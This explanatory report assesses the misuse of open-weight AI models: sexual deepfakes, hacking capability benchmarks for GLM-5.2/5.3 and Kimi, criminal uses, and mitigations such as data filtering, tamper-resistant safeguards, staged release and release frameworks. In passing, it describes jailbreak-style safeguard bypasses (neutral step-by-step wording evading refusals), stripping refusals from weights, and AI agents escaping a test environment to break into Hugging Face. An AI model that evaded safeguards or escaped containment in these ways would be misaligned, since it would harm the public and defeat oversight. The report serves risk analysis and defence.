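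Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles are worthwhile even when determined people can get round them. They cite research on digital piracy in which legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent after search engines removed links to pirated copies. The comparison is imperfect because a pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a sexual deepfake has no legitimate substitute. But obstacles probably deter some of the many teenagers who make these pictures with little technical skill.

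### Open video models

By 2025 open video models were good enough for the same thing to happen again. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of these models on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Each cell in the table shows the family's share of the sexual results, then its share of the ordinary ones.

| Model family | Reddit results | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
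|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four models as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, but HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each stand out on only one of the three measures. Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos, but also for 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. The counts cover sexual content in general, including videos of invented adults, so they are an indirect guide to deepfakes.

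The developers published very little about preventing this use. Alibaba's report on Wan has one sentence about filtering sexual material from the training data, and the company did not answer questions about it. None of the ten developers described testing what people could make their model do by fine-tuning it. Five of the licences, including those for Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, prohibited making intimate images of people without their consent, though such terms are hard to enforce.

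Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable video models without effective safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse. After Stable Diffusion, it is hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. It is less clear how much abuse better safeguards would have prevented, because almost none of the developers reported any safeguards, which leaves little to compare. Cosmos, the one model whose developers described testing for sexual content in detail, had very little sexual use. But its developers built it to help train robots, so few people would have chosen it for pornography.

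Open video models may also have contributed to the steep rise in AI-made videos of child abuse in 2025, although the IWF cautions that its count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

### Did open release cause the abuse?

People made sexual deepfakes long before Stable Diffusion, and MrDeepFakes had a market for made-to-order videos. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined 830 paid requests and found an average price of $87.50 among the 58 posts that gave one. Demand therefore existed before open image models, which made pictures much cheaper and faster to produce and meant users no longer needed an existing pornographic scene to paste a face into.

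The older tools are also weak evidence of what would happen without open release, because some of them were openly released themselves. DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, was free to download from GitHub, where its page linked to MrDeepFakes.

Comparing four image generators helps to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of lax rules on sexual content.

| | Developer restricted sexual content | Developer did much less |
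|---|---|---|
| Hosted | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale use for sexual deepfakes | Grok, around New Year 2026: at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| Open-weight | Stable Diffusion 2.x: 186 adult variants on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x: 37,075 adult variants on Civitai |

The figures in the table measure different things, and the models differ in quality and popularity. Still, the pattern suggests that how a developer handles sexual content matters a great deal, whether or not it publishes the weights. A permissive hosted service can do great harm, and an open model trained on filtered data is much less useful to an abuser.

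Open weights probably matter most for images of particular people and for child abuse material. The thousands of adapters for real people exist because hobbyists could train and share them without asking a developer. Offenders who make child abuse images also have a strong reason to avoid any service that might report them. Europol (2026) found that the general models most popular with such offenders on the dark web were all open, and concluded that improvements in open models were the main reason this material was developing so rapidly. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety expert, counts more than 500 open models that people use to make it, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. That number may include many variants of the same few models, but it fits the pattern in the hub surveys.

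Open release therefore very likely increased both kinds of abuse. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no count of the pictures people make at home, and some of those people would otherwise have used a permissive hosted service or an older tool.

Companies have less control over open models after release. After X restricted Grok, requests to undress women fell sharply. Nobody could restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same way, and Europol still listed the 2022 model among offenders' favourites in March 2026.

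## What followed the release of open language models?

Open image models were good enough to make sexual deepfakes almost as soon as they came out. Breaking into a well-defended network requires a much more capable model, and so far the models best at it have all been hosted. How much an open release helps hackers therefore depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up and whether criminals then use them.

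### A gap of months

To estimate the gap between open and hosted models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, finds the hosted model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technical person with no security training and the hardest requiring ten years' experience. In the second, they attacked simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

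Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both found it to be the best open-weight model for hacking at the time. CAISI published its evaluation as *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Hosted model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
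| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the 2026 figure is based on only two open models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

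CAISI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind leading US systems on hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two teams used different mixes of tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap is growing again.

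The gap in general ability may be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The 93-day figure probably doesn't apply to hacking, because Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

An open-weight model can also be much less capable than the best hosted models even when it trails them by only a short time. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model that was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The agencies also asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. The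 best hosted models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in ability in April, and no open-weight model had repeated it by July.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own once someone had given it access to the company's network. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

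Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, and may accept a lower success rate in exchange.

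AISI treats the gap between hosted and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar help from a model that nobody supervises. A four-month gap does little to help a hospital that takes six months to update its software.

### GLM-5.3, from August to October

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions.

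In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the test with the 41 Chrome flaws, it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5.

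Even so, 54.4 per cent was more than double GLM-5.2's score of 24.4. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved this solely by training GLM-5.2 further. It rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. A year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that extra training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss. Z.ai's result suggests that the small improvement was due to a limit of OpenAI's method or model, and that a well-funded group could make some released models considerably more dangerous.

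The weights came out later in August. The full model has 753 billion weights, so it needs nearly 400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per weight, far more than a home computer has. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that Anthropic got the Flash version to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, at Z.ai's prices for its hosted service.

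CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. A difference this small could easily be chance. At least on this test, an open-weight model had therefore matched one of April's two big advances within about five months.

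Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This weakness matters most when people use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service, since anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove the refusals.

CAISI's earlier work on GLM-5.2 suggests why the safeguards were weak. That model refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a published jailbreak. But it never refused when they had it work step by step on ten exploits without saying why. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests that state bad intentions, people can misuse it by not stating them, and much ordinary security work is worded in the same neutral way.

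In late October, the security company Irregular published results from testing GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical.

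Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can make a planted flaw easier to spot. Hosted models do this too, so the models' ranking may not change much. But a high score for finding flaws in well-known code, such as GLM-5.3's on CyberGym, may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software.

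Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Did the release do much damage?

Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic had warned in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and that this could severely harm economies and national security. Anthropic's researchers later tested GLM-5.3 and wrote that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

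Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Allen Institute's open OLMo models, disagreed in early October. By then the weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a new kind of risk. He also pointed out that events could disprove the predictions of unprecedented harm from the current open models.

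In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October, after a series of serious software flaws became known. He largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it and not a security expert. He now expected a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger in measured terms.

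Lambert is right that the boldest predictions had not come true. He quotes one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. But a month is a short time to look for harm. Victims often discover a break-in long after it happens, and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used, especially if they ran it on their own machines. Brockman's warning is hard to test because he did not say how much faster attacks would come, and almost any increase would fit it.

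A criminal also needs more than a single exploit to succeed. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, find something valuable among their files and turn it into money before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

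In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe was more worried about what a private model could do across a whole criminal operation. He describes an economy of specialists who break into networks, sell the access, trade attack tools and move the money. He thinks no single task holds most of these groups back, so a model that helps a bit with every task could change a great deal. Criminals running a model on their own machines could manage teams of hacking agents much as the people Anthropic caught had done with Claude, but without a developer to catch them.

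Saxe nevertheless favours wide access to strong models. The two positions are more compatible than they may seem, because if criminals can already run GLM-5.2 in private, withholding better models from the public mostly holds back defenders who would have obeyed the rules. The argument is weaker when the best hosted models are far ahead of the open ones, as they were in July 2026, because a restriction then still keeps the stronger models from criminals. The people defending the most important software can be given access without opening it to everyone.

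A Lawfare article goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems. Better defences would be useful whichever side is right about open weights. But delaying bad actors' access to dangerous models could still be worthwhile, because those defences take time to build.

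Most of the parties have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Saying that a model is almost too dangerous to release is also a way to advertise it, although Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the companies' profit margins would fall sharply if customers could get similar work from open models at a fraction of the price. Lambert has built his career partly on open models, and Saxe worked on the security of Meta's Llama models.

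These interests matter little when judging what GLM-5.3 can do, because two government institutes and a private security company also tested it and broadly agreed with Anthropic. They matter more for the predictions of harm, which nobody has yet been able to check in the same way. A few weeks before OpenAI's warning, agents that the company was evaluating had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping weights private had not prevented that attack.

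### The flaws of October 2026

The flaws that made Lambert nervous came so quickly that some people called the month "Black October". The best known were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to TechTarget, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because word of the flaws had leaked and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place.

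The Next Web reports that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. These are hosted models, so the researchers would have found the flaws in the same way if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. The discovery therefore provides very little evidence about open weights, but good evidence that researchers with a strong model can find serious flaws in code that people have relied on for decades.

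Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that are found. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. The security firm VulnCheck, quoted by Clubic in November, counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent. At that share, about twice as many flaws were exploited as in 2025, but most of the added flaws were not used in attacks.

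Open weights could still matter in the days after a fix comes out. Attackers then target people who have not yet installed it, and a model on their own computer could help them work faster without its developer watching. To show that this had happened in October, investigators would need traces of a particular model, for example on a seized computer or in the attack software. Lambert also mentions a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month, in which hackers may have taken billions of dollars. But criminals were robbing such exchanges long before these models existed, and he doesn't consider the industry a good place to look for a new effect.

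### Which models turn up in crime?

Most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking involve hosted models, partly because the developers of those models can see what customers do. The spies and extortionists described earlier used Claude, and insiders in romance scams mentioned ChatGPT. Open-weight models appear less often, and usually in cases where somebody has found the attackers' software or bought their product.

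Ukraine's computer emergency response team found one such case in July 2025. Attackers, probably a Russian state group known as APT28, had emailed Ukrainian officials a program that used a language model to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. The model was Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The program sent its requests to a copy hosted online through Hugging Face, because including the model would have made the file enormous. Somebody could therefore have cut off the attackers' access to that copy, even though the model's weights were open.

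Criminals also buy chatbots from other criminals. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two that reused the name of WormGPT, an earlier chatbot for cybercrime. One ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model.

| Case | Model | How users reached it | Who could cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude (hosted) | Accounts opened under false pretences | Anthropic |
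| First WormGPT chatbot, 2025 | Grok (hosted) | Resold access | xAI |
| Second WormGPT chatbot, 2025 | Mixtral (open-weight) | The seller's own service | The seller's suppliers, or the police |
| Attack on Ukrainian officials, 2025 | Qwen 2.5-Coder (open-weight) | A copy reached through Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

Some resellers steal the access they sell. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted OpenAI service and selling that access to others, who made harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. In such cases the developer's records show the misuse under an innocent customer's account, and that customer may also receive the bill. This weakens one of the main advantages of hosting, although Microsoft eventually noticed the pattern and shut the operation out.

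Attackers can also use open-weight models that other people have set up carelessly. Many people and companies run models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the same computer. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries. That count includes exposed machines whether or not anyone misused them. But another company, Pillar Security, described a group that searched for exposed AI servers and resold access to them. A criminal who uses one of these servers needs neither expensive hardware nor an account, and any trace leads to the server's owner.

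Models stripped of their safeguards are much easier to find in advertisements than in investigations, and it is hard to name a major break-in in which investigators have identified one. They may be rare in serious attacks because skilled hackers prefer better models and can often prompt a hosted one to help. They may also be common but leave no trace, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

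The quality of the criminals' work is another reason for caution. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, researchers worried that it would make automated, personalised hacking much cheaper, but one of them said the AI-made malware they had seen so far was poor (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The comment predates GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence of what criminals can make now.

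### What defenders have done with open models

Defenders have a practical reason to use open-weight models, since hosted ones sometimes refuse to help them. Filters can fail to distinguish a security team's request for a test attack from a criminal's. In 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused its security requests. The model was useful to the company because it lacked the safeguards whose absence worries Anthropic.

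A hosted service can reduce such refusals by checking who its customers are. Z.ai similarly planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions at first to partners and verified users. But once the weights were public, that restriction could apply only to Z.ai's own service.

Z.ai also used its models to look for flaws, and alongside GLM-5.3 it published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. The figure comes from the company selling the model and doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious. Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Restricted access can therefore also get strong models to defenders, but open weights reach small teams that companies wouldn't think to invite.

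Software flaws may now be harder to fix than to find. In November, Infosecurity Magazine described VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. It counted 217 that maintainers had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to them. Until somebody fixes those flaws and users install the fixes, an attacker with a good enough model may be able to find them too.

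## How can a developer lower the risk of an open release?

A developer can do most to prevent misuse of an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. At that stage, the developer can choose what the model learns, try to make the safeguards hard to remove, delay the release or keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, the developer depends largely on its licence and on other companies, such as model hubs, to limit misuse.

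### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can lower the risk of an open release by leaving material about dangerous viruses out of the training data. If the developer only trains the model to refuse questions about these viruses, the weights still contain what it learned, and anyone who removes the refusals can get at it. If the model never learned the material, someone who wanted to misuse it would have to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise, data and computing power than removing refusals.

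O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, using the same design but different training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered versions, software searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which used the context to check whether they concerned the unwanted subjects. It used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

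The team then tested the models with harmless questions about related biology. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. However, the team left virology and medical genomics out of its check on ordinary biology because they overlapped with the removed material. The filtered models might well be noticeably less useful to a vaccine researcher.

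Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a well-funded group could mount a much larger one.

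Filtering did not help when the information came from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can connect it to a search engine. The team points out that a person could also use the search engine without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a capable model could explain a difficult paper in addition to finding it. Adding another defence made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together.

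The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether filtering would stop a leading model from helping someone in a laboratory. A stronger model might also infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

Filtering the training data is also of little use against fraud and propaganda, because a model that can write a polite business email can write a phishing email. It works better against sexual images, although many users rejected Stable Diffusion 2.0 after its developer filtered such images out of the training data.

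### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is hard to separate from useful abilities, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is usually good at finding bugs to exploit. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI dealt with this before its open release in autumn 2026. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability kept rising with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage, removed both, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

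The company then tested how often several models could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

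Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, so attackers still got a much better tool.

This is consistent with the biology experiment, because Moonshot began filtering much later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with more training, so anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was still in the weights. A developer that filtered from the start might get a larger reduction, but it would probably lose some coding ability too.

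Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid making open models the most capable hacking tools available. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Later government tests fit this claim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks, and Mythos 5 had come out in June. However, a developer that promises only to stay a few months behind can keep that promise while releasing more and more dangerous models, as long as the hosted ones keep improving.

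Moonshot published results with and without filtering, which developers rarely do. Maier suggests asking other companies for the same comparison. It would show whether a filter had much effect, although an outside group would have to repeat the test for the figures to be fully convincing.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. The table summarises the main methods that Tse et al. and O'Brien et al. discuss.

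| Method | Aim | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training against simulated tampering | Keep the safeguards working after someone alters the weights | Struggled in independent tests and made the model less fluent |
| "Unlearning" | Make the model forget dangerous knowledge | Often hid the knowledge without removing it |
| "Circuit breaking" | Scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text | Worked well against hostile prompts but wore off quickly with further training |
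| Removable modules | Keep a dangerous ability in one part of the model and leave that part out of the release | Shown only in small models |
| Encryption or hardware keys | Let the model run only with permission | Not yet shown in a leading model |

Independent tests are very important because a safeguard may resist the attacks its inventors thought of but fail against another. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Some leading unlearning methods failed after very little effort. Circuit breaking stopped working even after further training unrelated to weapons, so an honest company could remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

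Because one expert can share an altered copy with everyone else, a safeguard has to withstand the most skilled attacker, not just the average one. The largest models also need the strongest protection, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

Developers can also publish a separate filter alongside the weights. A company building a homework helper may want it, but someone intent on misuse will leave it out. Such filters mainly prevent accidents and stop people who don't know how to switch them off.

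### Releasing in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to learn from releasing a model gradually. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, spam and abuse. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. Between releases, it watched for signs of misuse online and worked with outside researchers.

A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and readers in a Cornell study found much of the model's output credible. Those readers rated text from the largest version only slightly higher than text from the second largest, which suggested that releasing the largest version would add little risk. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but the company did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. OpenAI found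 people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

It is hard to know how much the delay contributed to this result. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so fraudsters had little reason to use it. The delay also lost its effect early, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, about two and a half months before OpenAI released it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes the general point that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can choose that one.

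Developers now usually offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later. This gives them a chance to see how people misuse the model while they can still intervene. Moonshot planned a 12-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, similar to Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3.

These periods were probably too short for a thorough public check. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 and AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro both appeared after the weights were public. A delay helps more if outsiders can finish their tests before the release and the developer is prepared to cancel it over the results. Otherwise, the delay mainly gives defenders a little extra time to prepare.

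### Licences that forbid misuse

A developer can also attach conditions to the weights. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences that let people use and share a model but forbid certain harmful uses. Several developers adopted the idea, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found similar bans on defamation and harassment in the licences for BigScience's models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

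Most popular models are released without bans on particular uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models used permissive open-source licences, which do not allow such bans. Where a ban exists, Tse and colleagues note that it often disappears when someone alters the model and uploads the new version.

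A developer may also be unable to enforce a ban in court. These licences rely on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that nobody knows whether copyright covers a model's weights. The developer also has to discover the misuse first. Yet *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that Meta and Stability AI both cited their use policies when the US government asked about the risks of open weights.

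There is little direct evidence on whether people obey a model's terms of use. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 45 open-source software projects in sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, and found that 25 appeared to break the terms of a model they used. All 25 cases involved hosted models, mainly because few of the open-weight models had such terms. The projects came from fields where breaches are especially likely, so the rate elsewhere may be lower. But these developers were working in public with no apparent wish to harm anyone, and many still seem to have ignored the terms or never read them.

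Large companies are more likely to comply with a licence, because they have lawyers and could lose a lawsuit. A licence may therefore keep a bank from using a model to make decisions the model was not designed for. It will do little to deter a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious laws.

### When should a developer hold back?

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for deciding whether to release a powerful model's weights. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together.

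| Dimension | What the developer considers | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model and who will oversee them | People can use it anywhere, without the developer's filters or records |
| Threat source | Who might misuse it, and with what skill and money | An expert can strip the safeguards and pass the model to beginners |
| Enabling capability | What the model could help someone do | The developer must include abilities that others could add by fine-tuning |
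| Societal resilience | How well society could withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

A release is too risky when the combined danger from the environment, the likely attackers and the model's abilities exceeds what society can absorb. Developers should therefore withhold an open-weight model at a lower level of ability than they would a hosted one. They sort models into three zones: they can publish a "green" model's weights in full, should limit or stage a "yellow" model's release, and should suspend a "red" model's release.

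The framework improves on testing only a model's abilities because it takes defences into account. If hospitals updated their software within days, the same hacking model would do less damage. But resilience varies between countries and an open model can be downloaded in any of them, so a developer in a well-defended country could sensibly judge a model safe enough at home and still expose hospitals abroad. The framework also relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

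The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Many of its measures, such as limiting access to approved researchers, work only until the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but Anthropic's researchers later bypassed its safeguards easily. By the framework's reasoning, safeguards that weak should have counted for very little in the decision to publish.

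The framework is also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act allows open release and exempts developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if they plan to publish the weights.

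A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it focuses on precautions before release because developers can't easily monitor open models afterward. Someone who substantially changes a model's abilities or risks can become subject to a developer's duties. This rule could work for a company that sells an altered model, but it is much harder to apply to someone who uploads one anonymously.

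The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended watching for signs that this had changed. Zhang notes that government bodies in the US and Britain recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but lets them decide whether to release a model.

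The US government has also tried to limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and in July 2026 it accused Moonshot of using banned ones. These controls may slow the training of new open models, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

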